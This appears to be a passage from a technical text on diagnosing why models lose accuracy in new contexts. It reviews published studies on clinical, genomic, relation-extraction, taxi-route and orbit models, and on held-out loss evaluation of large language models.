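The cheapest checks come first, and each narrows down what the later ones have to explain.

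| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the within-context reference on the same test data | It does about as badly as the model | A less predictable context, or noisy labels |
| 2. Recalibrate on some local data and score on the rest | Most of the excess loss disappears | Poor calibration |
| 3. Reweight the test data so that familiar types of input are as common as in training | The loss returns to its old level | More hard or unfamiliar inputs |
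| | The loss stays high | A changed relation or different labels |
| 4. Train a classifier to tell the contexts apart by their inputs | It succeeds by using a feature that check 3 ignored | Different measurement, or a kind of unfamiliar input that nobody had listed |
| 5. Have the same people relabel a sample from both contexts | The drop shrinks | Different labelling |
| 6. Retrain without a suspect feature | The score falls in the training contexts and rises in the new one | A shortcut |
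| 7. Retrain on half of the training data | The loss in the new context rises clearly | Too little training data |

If check 4 reveals a new feature, check 3 is worth repeating with that feature included. Several causes often act together, and then each check removes only part of the drop.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for credit-scoring models. It tests for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining drop to the model. That last step is risky because the remainder also includes the effects of any untested causes, such as a new definition of default.

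Diagnosis uses up the context, so the final test needs a different one.

### Debray's framework: compare the samples first

A good score in a new hospital is weak evidence that a model generalises if the hospital's patients are just like those in the training data. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues therefore measure how similar the two groups of patients are before interpreting the score (*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, 2015). Their three-step framework is for clinical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome.

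1. Fit a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts which sample each patient came from, using the original model's inputs and the outcome. An AUC near 0.5 means that the samples are alike. Also compare the mean and standard deviation of the original model's predicted log-odds in the two samples. A larger spread makes patients easier to rank, which tends to raise the AUC.
2. Measure the original model's AUC and calibration in the new sample. For calibration, fit
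$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = a + b \times \text{predicted log-odds}.$$
The intercept $a$, estimated with $b$ fixed at 1, should be 0. A negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. The slope $b$, estimated with $a$ free, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.
3. Interpret the two together. Good performance on a similar sample shows that the result is reproducible, and good performance on a different one is evidence that the model transfers. If performance is poor, adjust the intercept, then the slope, and re-estimate individual effects only if that isn't enough.

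Debray and colleagues illustrated this with a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis from eight pieces of information about a patient.

| | Development sample | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Share with thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
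| AUC of the thrombosis model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The model's predicted risks were furthest off in Study 3, where the true odds of thrombosis were about 1.9 times the predicted odds. The AUC doesn't measure this error, and it was highest in Study 3, as expected, because the predicted risks were more spread out there.

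Study 1 shows a weakness of the first step. Its patients were almost indistinguishable from the development sample, yet the model overestimated their risk, predicting 20%, for example, when the actual risk was about 13%. Since the inputs were so similar, the likely causes are a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome or a difference in diagnosis. A membership AUC near 0.5 is therefore not a reason to end the search for a cause, even though the membership model includes the outcome.

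The framework needs the same variables in both samples. Individual records are preferable, but the means and covariances of the development sample can be enough. The samples don't have to overlap, but if they didn't, the membership AUC would be 1, and the framework would show that the test was demanding but not why the model failed. For sequences, the membership model needs summary features, such as length, topic or the proportions of each DNA letter. This model can overfit, so its AUC should be calculated on held-out data.

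### Splitting the drop into changed inputs and a changed relation

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, go further and assign a share of the drop to each kind of change. Their method compares the two contexts on a "shared distribution" made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both. With $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for how common input $x$ is in the training context and in the new one, the shared distribution is proportional to

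$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the model's average loss on held-out data from the training context, $L_P$, and on labelled data from the new one, $L_Q$.
2. Train a classifier to predict which context an input came from, adjusting its probabilities if the two samples differ in size.
3. Weight each training-context example by the probability that it came from the new context, and each new-context example by the probability that it came from the training context. Inputs that are typical of only one context get little weight.
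4. Calculate the weighted average losses, $L_P^S$ and $L_Q^S$.
5. Split the drop into three parts:

$$L_Q - L_P = \underbrace{(L_P^S - L_P)}_{\text{more hard inputs}} + \underbrace{(L_Q^S - L_P^S)}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{(L_Q - L_Q^S)}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

Suppose that a heart model meets three types of recording:

| Recording | Share in training context | Share in new context | Error in training context | Error in new context |
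|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| With a pacemaker | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| From a child | 0% | 20% | – | 50% |

The average error rises from 8% in the training context to 24% in the new one. On the shared distribution, which is two-thirds ordinary recordings and one-third pacemaker recordings, the error is 10% in the training context and 13.3% in the new one. Of the 16-point rise, 2 points therefore come from harder inputs, 3.3 from a changed relation between inputs and targets, and 10.7 from unfamiliar inputs. The relation may also be different in children, but the training data include no children, so the two contexts can't be compared on them.

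Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, where a model had to predict whether a person was employed. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| Training data and new context | More hard inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Remedy, with accuracy in the new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without data on education | 0.8 points | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education: 61% to 70% |
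| Only people up to 25, to the general population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages: 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to the general population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data: 69% to 80% |

The method correctly separated changed inputs from a changed relation each time, but it was less good at choosing a remedy. In the last case it attributed the largest part of the drop to unfamiliar inputs, which would suggest collecting more data, but reweighting the existing data was enough. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary.

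They also used it to find out why adversarial training, which hides the source of the data from a model, had failed on the satellite images in WILDS. An ordinary model lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, all because the inputs had changed. The adversarially trained model lost only 1.7 points from changed inputs, but it lost another 5.3 because the relation between its internal features and the land use had changed, so hiding the period the images came from changed the cause of the loss without solving the problem.

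The method needs the two contexts to overlap. If the classifier can always tell them apart, no input is common to both and the decomposition is invalid. With text, classifiers often come close to this, as Fomin's source classifier showed. One check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each example. If ten recordings out of 1,000 have nearly all the weight, the result depends on about ten recordings.

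Describing the inputs more coarsely, for instance by length and topic, increases the overlap. But any difference that the description omits can then look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as education did in Maryland. The middle term also rises if outcomes in the new context are merely less predictable, so the within-context reference is still necessary. The method handles only two contexts at a time and only average losses, which excludes F1 and AUC.

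Newer methods try to measure the change in the data directly. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) uses two classifiers to separate a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. On 202 pairs of datasets, it distinguished the two kinds of shift with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.90 for an existing classifier-based test. With many input variables, it underestimates changes in the relation. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) reports that the usual estimate of the distance between two sets of inputs is too high in such data, and proposes a correction. These measures complement a decomposition of the loss, because a large change in the data does not necessarily hurt a particular model.

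### Mouse-trained models on human DNA

In one of the most thorough diagnoses of a sequence predictor, *Domain adaptive neural networks improve cross-species prediction of transcription factor binding*, Cochran, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict whether a protein binds to a 500-letter window of DNA. They used mouse and human liver data for four proteins (CTCF, CEBPA, HNF4A and RXRA). In both species, they held out chromosome 1 for choosing models and chromosome 2 for testing. They trained five networks for each protein and species, and used only data from the training species to decide when to stop training.

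On each species' test chromosome, networks trained on that species always did at least as well as those trained on the other. The gap was wider on human DNA, so Cochran and colleagues concentrated on the mouse-trained networks' errors there. They looked for windows that the mouse-trained networks got wrong and the human-trained ones got right, with predicted probabilities that differed by more than 0.5.

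Most of the false alarms unique to the mouse-trained networks came from Alu elements, which are repeats that occur only in primates and make up about 10% of the human genome. On average, 89% of these false alarms overlapped an Alu, compared with 21% of all unbound windows and 18% of the false alarms that both kinds of network made. By contrast, only 6% of the missed binding sites unique to the mouse-trained networks overlapped an Alu, compared with 15% of binding sites in general.

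Cochran and colleagues then did the equivalent of check 6 in reverse, retraining the human networks without any windows containing Alus or related repeats. These networks did substantially worse for every protein except CTCF and raised false alarms on Alus much as the mouse-trained networks had, but they did not miss the same binding sites. Because this reproduces the false alarms within one species, it is much stronger evidence than the overlap figures that unfamiliar inputs cause them. It does not explain the misses. Cochran and colleagues suggest that some of these may reflect real differences in how the proteins behave in the two species.

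To address this, they added a second output to the network that predicted the species each sequence came from. During training they reversed the signal from this output, so that the shared first layer learned to ignore features that distinguish mouse from human. The training data included unlabelled human DNA but no human binding data. The adapted network raised far fewer false alarms on Alus, and average precision improved moderately for three proteins but not at all for CTCF. The number of misses hardly changed, and most of the gap between species remained. They also tested 53 more pairs of datasets. Alus accounted for at least a third of the mouse-specific false alarms in 43 of these pairs, and the adapted network reduced that share in 46.

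In *"Frustratingly easy" domain adaptation for cross-species transcription factor binding prediction*, Ebeid, Balcı and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and added a simpler method, which matches the means and covariances of the network's internal representations across species. The scores are average precision on human DNA after training on mouse binding data.

| Protein | No adaptation | Reversed species signal | Matched means and covariances |
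|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.581 | 0.553 | 0.580 |
| CEBPA | 0.183 | 0.209 | 0.233 |
| HNF4A | 0.157 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| RXRA | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.190 |

Reversing the species signal made predictions worse for CTCF, and in the human-to-mouse direction it also made them worse for the other three. None of these networks performed nearly as well as one trained on human data.

In a second experiment with a partly different set of proteins, networks trained on macaque, mouse, rat and dog data beat a human-trained network on all four proteins, even without adaptation. Leaving out the macaque data usually hurt performance most, perhaps partly because macaques, like humans, are primates and have Alus. These results suggest that a lack of varied training data was also part of the original problem. But Ebeid and colleagues used labelled human data to choose when to stop training, so the experiment isn't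 a clean test on an unseen species.

The gap also depends on the protein. *Decoding TF-Specific Predictability in Cross-Species Binding Site Inference* compares 137 proteins across 425 pairs of human and mouse datasets and reports that predictions transfer much better for some proteins than for others. Adding information about partner proteins and the state of the surrounding DNA helped most for proteins without a clear binding pattern. Treating repeats differently could not have fixed the problem for these proteins.

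### Surface patterns in relation extraction

In relation extraction, a model decides whether a text states a particular relation between two things. *Generalization of NLP Models* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of BioBERT, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The model looked for statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). On the official test set, 62.5% of the relations it reported were correct. Experts then checked 30 of its high-confidence reports from new research abstracts and found that 6 (20%) were correct.

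Elangovan and colleagues suspected that BioBERT relied on a shortcut, though the usual explanation for the drop would be that the new abstracts were unlike the training data. To test for a shortcut, they built a much simpler model to imitate BioBERT, a small decision tree that used common words and a few surface patterns, such as how often the text names each protein and how close the names are to a word like "phosphorylates". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The tree's kappa was 0.55 with the correct test labels, 0.73 with BioBERT's predictions on the same texts, and 0.85 with its predictions on the new abstracts. So these words and patterns predicted BioBERT's answers better than they predicted the correct ones.

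The evidence for a shortcut is good but incomplete. Elangovan and colleagues found the patterns by studying BioBERT's predictions, so the two were likely to match to some extent. Precision could also have fallen because the relation was rarer in the new abstracts. On the test set, BioBERT found 15 of the 44 relations and reported 9 false ones. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate, precision would drop to 20% if only about 2% of the protein pairs in the new abstracts had the relation, compared with 12.5% in the test set. Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the experts checked only high-confidence reports, which should have been more accurate.

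A more direct test is to edit the texts. Elangovan and colleagues recommend pairing each test example with a slightly altered version that has a different correct label, and giving credit only if the model gets both right. A model that relies on the distance between names would fail on many of these pairs.

The imitation method can't rule out that a model uses shortcuts. On a second dataset, about proteins and chemicals, the kappa between the tree's predictions and BioBERT's was at most 0.50, and Elangovan and colleagues found no clear pattern. BioBERT could still have been using many rarer patterns that a small tree can't capture.

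*Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025), a more recent study of biographical relations such as where a person was born, found problems in both the models and the labels. Models that scored higher on their own dataset did not transfer better, and the quality of the training data mattered more than similar vocabulary. Datasets also differed in what they counted as "no relation", so the same prediction could be correct in one dataset and wrong in another. In some cases, a language model given no training examples beat every model trained on another dataset.

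## What success on other contexts does and does not show

A good score in a new context needs explaining as much as a bad one does. The model may have learned something that holds widely, or the new context may lack the conditions that would expose its mistakes.

### Passing for poor reasons

The held-out contexts may be too much like the training contexts. Debray's membership model, which is trained to tell two samples apart, helps to detect this. A crude baseline also helps, such as the average gene activity that gave better predictions than Schreiber's networks on a new cell type.

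A shortcut can also hold in every context. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs using chest tubes as a cue, because the tubes often appeared in its training images. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition after diagnosing it. Since many hospitals do this, the shortcut could still work at a hospital held out for testing. To detect it, evaluators can separately score the cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Here, those are the untreated patients, who also most need a diagnosis.

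Adding contexts helps only if the shortcut changes between them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST, the tinted digits used in DomainBed. A predictor that used only colour would be right 90% of the time in one context, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, so it would pass a test on the second and fail badly on the third. When the researchers added a fourth context in which colour was related to the label in the usual direction, the worst score stayed far below the median. When the relationship in the added context was reversed, the two scores were much closer.

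Public test contexts also become less informative as developers tune against them. Suppose 100 groups submit equally good methods, and luck moves each score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring method will look about 2.5 points better than it is, even if every group followed the rules. Pretrained weights are another possible source of leakage, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* criticises the usual definition of the task for not addressing them. The best check is a single test on a context collected after the developers fixed the method and the weights.

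Finally, an average can hide a failure. Separate scores for each hospital show where the model does badly, but they can still hide poor performance on one group of patients across all the hospitals. Evaluators should therefore choose the groups that matter before the test and score each group in each context.

### Does familiar accuracy already predict the result?

There would be little need for cross-context validation if accuracy on familiar data determined accuracy everywhere else. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a relation almost that strong. They tested a wide range of models on data like their training data and on shifted data, and the two accuracies were strongly correlated. This held for variants of two standard photograph collections (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), satellite and wildlife images, and a synthetic object-pose task. It also held across architectures,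 settings, training set sizes and lengths of training.

The relation is close to a straight line on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a point on the normal curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, models with familiar accuracies of 84% and 98% would score about 69% and 94% on the new data. The familiar scores alone predict which model will do better, but $a$ and $b$ can only come from testing some models in the new context. Even a perfect line therefore leaves the size of the drop to be measured. The correlation was also weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

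Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. Pooled validation keeps the settings that score best on familiar data, so when the two accuracies trade off, it discards the models that would have done best on shifted data. Studies that use it therefore can't discover the trade-off. Teney, Oh and colleagues claim only that exceptions occur, so the many datasets on which the two accuracies rise together don't refute their finding.

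In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question the datasets that do follow the line. Relying on a shortcut lowers a model's score in a new context only if the shortcut's link with the outcome reverses or becomes much weaker there. If the link persists, models that use the shortcut do better in both contexts, which helps to produce the line. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line, so they consider these datasets unfit for testing robustness to shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change many correlations at once.

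If models' accuracy on a dataset correlates closely with their accuracy on the training distribution, the dataset is probably a poor test for shortcuts, but it can still be the right test for other purposes. A company that wants to know how its model will do at typical new hospitals should test it at typical hospitals. The lack of a correlation also doesn't prove that a test detects shortcuts, since badly labelled data could break the correlation too.

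The line can also result from averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several benchmarks and recorded which test examples each model got right. They searched for subsets of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and checked the pattern on models left out of the search. For chest X-rays from a held-out hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs. The overall correlation was still positive because accuracy on the other 23% of the images rose steeply enough to outweigh the decline.

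Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most often misclassified examples showed almost no correlation, so the reversal isn't just caused by taking a subset or by difficult images. The largest subset with a clear negative correlation was 47% of the test set for a collection of online comments, but only 6% for PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles. The search selects examples because they show a reversal, so groups of patients chosen in advance would probably show a weaker one.

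### Choosing a cancer model that will carry over

Common advice is to prefer a simpler model to the one with the best cross-validation score, because simple models are supposedly more likely to generalise. Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024) tested this advice in *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection*. Their models used the activity of about 16,000 genes, rather than a sequence, to predict whether a cancer had a mutation in a particular gene. The two contexts were 9,074 tumours from patients and 1,402 cancer cell lines.

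For each mutated gene, the researchers fitted logistic regressions with 21 strengths of a penalty that removes less useful inputs. They compared two ways of choosing between these models, both of which used only held-out data from the training context. One took the best-scoring model, and the other took the simplest model among the top quarter. An earlier draft of the study, *Smaller models do not exhibit superior generalization performance* (2023), reports how many genes each method did better on in the other context.

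| Training and test contexts | Best-scoring model did better | Simplest good model did better | Both rules chose the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours to cell lines | 31 | 15 | 25 |
| Cell lines to tumours | 24 | 19 | 27 |

Simpler models had no general advantage. The evidence that they are worse is weaker, because the results for different genes come from the same samples and the second row is nearly a tie.

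The draft concludes that good cross-validation performance is a sufficient proxy for performance in other contexts. The results support using cross-validation to choose a model, but not to predict its score in another context. Models trained on tumours usually did about as well on cell lines as on held-out tumours, but most models trained on cell lines did worse on tumours. One exception among the tumour-trained models was the model for the gene IDH1, which did well on held-out tumours and poorly on cell lines, perhaps because the collection has few cell lines from brain tumours with IDH1 mutations.

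### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can also pass a demanding test without having learned the process behind the data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi routes because the street map that constrains them is known. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence contains an origin, a destination and the turns between them, written as compass directions. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths, and on random walks. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

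On the unseen pairs, almost 100% of the transformers' predicted next turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing some turns with other legal ones, chosen at random. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
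|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The three models performed almost equally well on the original test. Random walks probably helped because they include many of the unusual positions a driver can end up in after a detour.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why legal next moves are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. A better test compares longer continuations. For models trained on street routes, if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. On a measure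 of how well models follow this rule, where a perfect map scores 1, the model trained on random walks scored 0.50 and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

They also tried to reconstruct the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The reconstructed map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

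Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion after examining the random-walk model's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, at least 90% of the time, that the taxi was there. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position. In 93% of 200 test cases the model then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The model therefore has an accurate map and uses it. They argue that it makes mistakes because it loses track of its position on unfamiliar routes. In the map reconstruction test, for example, the origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

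Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of successful routes under heavy detours from 63% to 72%. That supports their explanation, but 28% of the routes still failed. For the shortest-route model, only 13% of intersections met the same 90% standard, so the original criticism still applies to it. The random-walk model, by contrast, mainly needs training on longer and stranger routes. Neither problem was visible in the high scores on unseen pairs.

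### Predictors trained on planetary orbits

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On held-out solar systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. If each solar system counts as a context, the model generalised almost perfectly across contexts.

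They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. After more training on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

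*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the model was built. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions their model could use.

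In a model given 100 past positions, the size and shape of the elliptical orbit could be read from the activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the forces less accurately (about 0.9). In a model given only two positions, the forces could be read almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately. The first model resembles Kepler's geometric description of orbits, and the second resembles Newton's explanation of them in terms of forces. The model given 100 positions predicted future positions better, so a developer who chose by prediction error would have rejected the model that represented the forces more accurately.

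This was a simplified version of the original task. Also, reading a quantity from a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would cope better with situations far outside its training data, but did not test this. A system with two very heavy planets would be a natural test, because their orbits are not exact ellipses but Newton's law still applies.

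Someone who only needs the positions of planets in ordinary solar systems may not care which description the model has learned, but it matters for discovering a law or predicting what happens after something changes the system.

### What a pass supports

If the test contexts are a fair sample of those where people will use the model, and nobody used them to design or tune it, a pass is evidence that this version of the model will probably do about as well in another context from the same population, within a prediction interval for a new context. Three stronger claims need other tests.

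Success on other contexts does not show that the model will work in any new one, because the next context may differ in a way that none of the others did. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove lower bounds on the number of training contexts needed for low error in the test context, and they attribute disappointing results on DomainBed to having too few. Developers can look for the model's limits by testing it on contexts that differ as much as possible, but they should claim success only for the range of conditions they covered.

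A claim about deliberate interventions needs an experiment. Suppose a model of hospital event logs learns that patients who receive a certain drug die more often, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. The prediction may hold at every hospital where doctors do this, but it would be a bad reason to stop giving the drug, which may be keeping some of those patients alive. A randomised trial could measure the drug's effect. In a simulated setting, researchers can make the change themselves, as Vafa and colleagues did with detours.

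Hostile inputs are different because an attacker looks for cases where the model fails. The taxi experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. With 75% of turns replaced at random, the random-walk model completed 74% of its routes, but it completed only 51% when each replacement was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Real attackers can also learn from failed attempts and try again. Even if a classifier that detects malicious prompts has passed on every held-out dataset, it therefore also needs testing by people or programs that repeatedly try to get past it, with a stated limit on time or attempts.

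## Language models tested on text kept out of training

Leave-one-context-out validation requires training a new model for every context held out. For a large language model, a single training run can take months and may use much of the public internet as data, so evaluators don't retrain the model for each split. Instead, they have to find text that wasn't in its training data and test the finished model on that.

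### Where unread text comes from

A developer can exclude some text before training starts. This gives the clearest record of what the model was trained on, but only the developer can do it, and copies of excluded public text may remain in the training data. If a developer excludes one newspaper, the training data may still include the same news agency reports from dozens of others.

Private text, such as a company's internal code, has fewer copies. But outsiders can't inspect it or confirm that it stayed out of training, and one company's documents are a single context, however many there are.

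Anyone can test a language model on text written after its training data end. But a test set that is new to one model may appear in the training data of the next, so comparing models over several years requires a new test set and new scores for every old model. The score also combines the effect of the new period with the effect of anything else unfamiliar about the text.

Calculating log loss also requires the probability the model gave each token, and some companies don't release these probabilities for their newest models.

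### From a few corpora to 546 domains

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They tested the models on held-out pages from the same collection, and also on books, Wikipedia and a broad crawl of the web. As loss on WebText2 fell, loss on the other corpora fell by about the same amount, so the gap stayed roughly constant. How long a model had trained to reach a given WebText2 loss made no difference to its loss on the other corpora. However, all of these corpora consist mostly of ordinary English prose, so the test contexts were fairly similar to the training data.

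In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) compared language models on news and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. One model had trained only on earlier text, while a control model had trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The first model's perplexity was between about 6% and 16% higher, depending on the corpus, and it got worse as the test text moved further from the training period. Making the model larger did not solve the problem. Because both models were tested on the same text, the difference can't come from 2018 and 2019 being harder to predict, so it is close to an excess loss.

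Paloma, the benchmark by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, tests models on a much wider range of text. Its 2024 version covers 546 domains from 16 sources (the first draft had 585), including academic fields, the 100 most active Reddit forums and 100 programming languages. To see how much the training corpus matters, Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models with the same tokenizer and settings, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. Three of the corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the other three added sources such as books, academic papers and code.

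The three models trained only on Common Crawl had extremely high perplexity in a few domains. One reached 391,171 on the arXiv papers in one collection but only 14 on an overlapping set of academic papers in another. Its result on the first collection was far worse than the perplexity of about 50,000 it would have had by giving equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. That collection keeps the papers' LaTeX, a markup language for formulas and layout, which the cleaning filters for the web corpus had probably removed from the training data. Another Common Crawl model had a perplexity of 21,652 on a programming language for music. An average over ordinary web pages would not have shown either failure.

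A low score in one domain can also be misleading. The model trained on The Pile, a mixed corpus, did much better than the others on some academic fields and programming languages, but with no consistent pattern. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it benefited from exposure to those domains rather than becoming better at science and code in general. They also found that about 5% of the vocabulary accounts for roughly half of total loss, so overall loss mostly reflects how well a model predicts very common strings.

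To keep test text out of training, the researchers searched the training corpora for exact copies of test paragraphs and deleted any document that contained one. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, since short ones can match by coincidence. They did not filter code this way. Code consists largely of short lines that recur in unrelated programs, so deleting every document with a matching line would have removed much of the code in the corpus. The best way to keep a body of code out of training is therefore to set it aside before collecting anything else, which is easiest for a company's own code.

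### Predicting loss on one corpus from loss on another

If the constant offset that Kaplan and colleagues found held everywhere, a single held-out corpus would be enough, because one loss would determine all the others. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a more flexible relation. For a model's losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ on two corpora, it has the form

$$L_B \approx E_B + K\,(L_A - E_A)^{\kappa},$$

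where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the lowest losses that more training could reach and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting both constants to 1 gives Kaplan's offset. The fitted curves made good predictions for models trained with 20 times the computation of the largest one used in the fit.

In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues then found that the constants depend mainly on the training data. Changing the training corpus altered the relation, while changing the model's size, tokenizer or training settings generally had little effect. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, hardly changed it. The models were small by current standards, but the finding is consistent with the results from Paloma's six corpora.

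A lower loss on code alone therefore doesn't show whether a model predicts everything better or was trained on more code. Suppose the lowest reachable loss is 1.7 on web text and 0.5 on code, and $\kappa$ is 1. With $K = 0.6$, a model that improves from 2.7 to 2.2 on web text improves from 1.1 to 0.8 on code. Now suppose the developer adds enough code to the training data to lower $K$ to 0.3. A model with a loss of 2.7 on web text then also scores 0.8 on code, the same as the model that reached 2.2 on web text with the original training mix.

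### OpenAI's losses on its own code

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models, the largest public record of this kind. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in AI depends on training better compressors of text, which is equivalent to training better predictors.

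All the models were scored on one fixed set of code from OpenAI's internal codebase. The company had used its own code this way before. According to a Weights & Biases account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, the company deliberately kept its code out of the training data and relied on it more than on public benchmarks, because large models had often already seen the benchmark questions or close variants of them.

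The chart gives log-perplexity, another name for log loss in nats. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probability the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 47%.

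METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the losses plotted against release date. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

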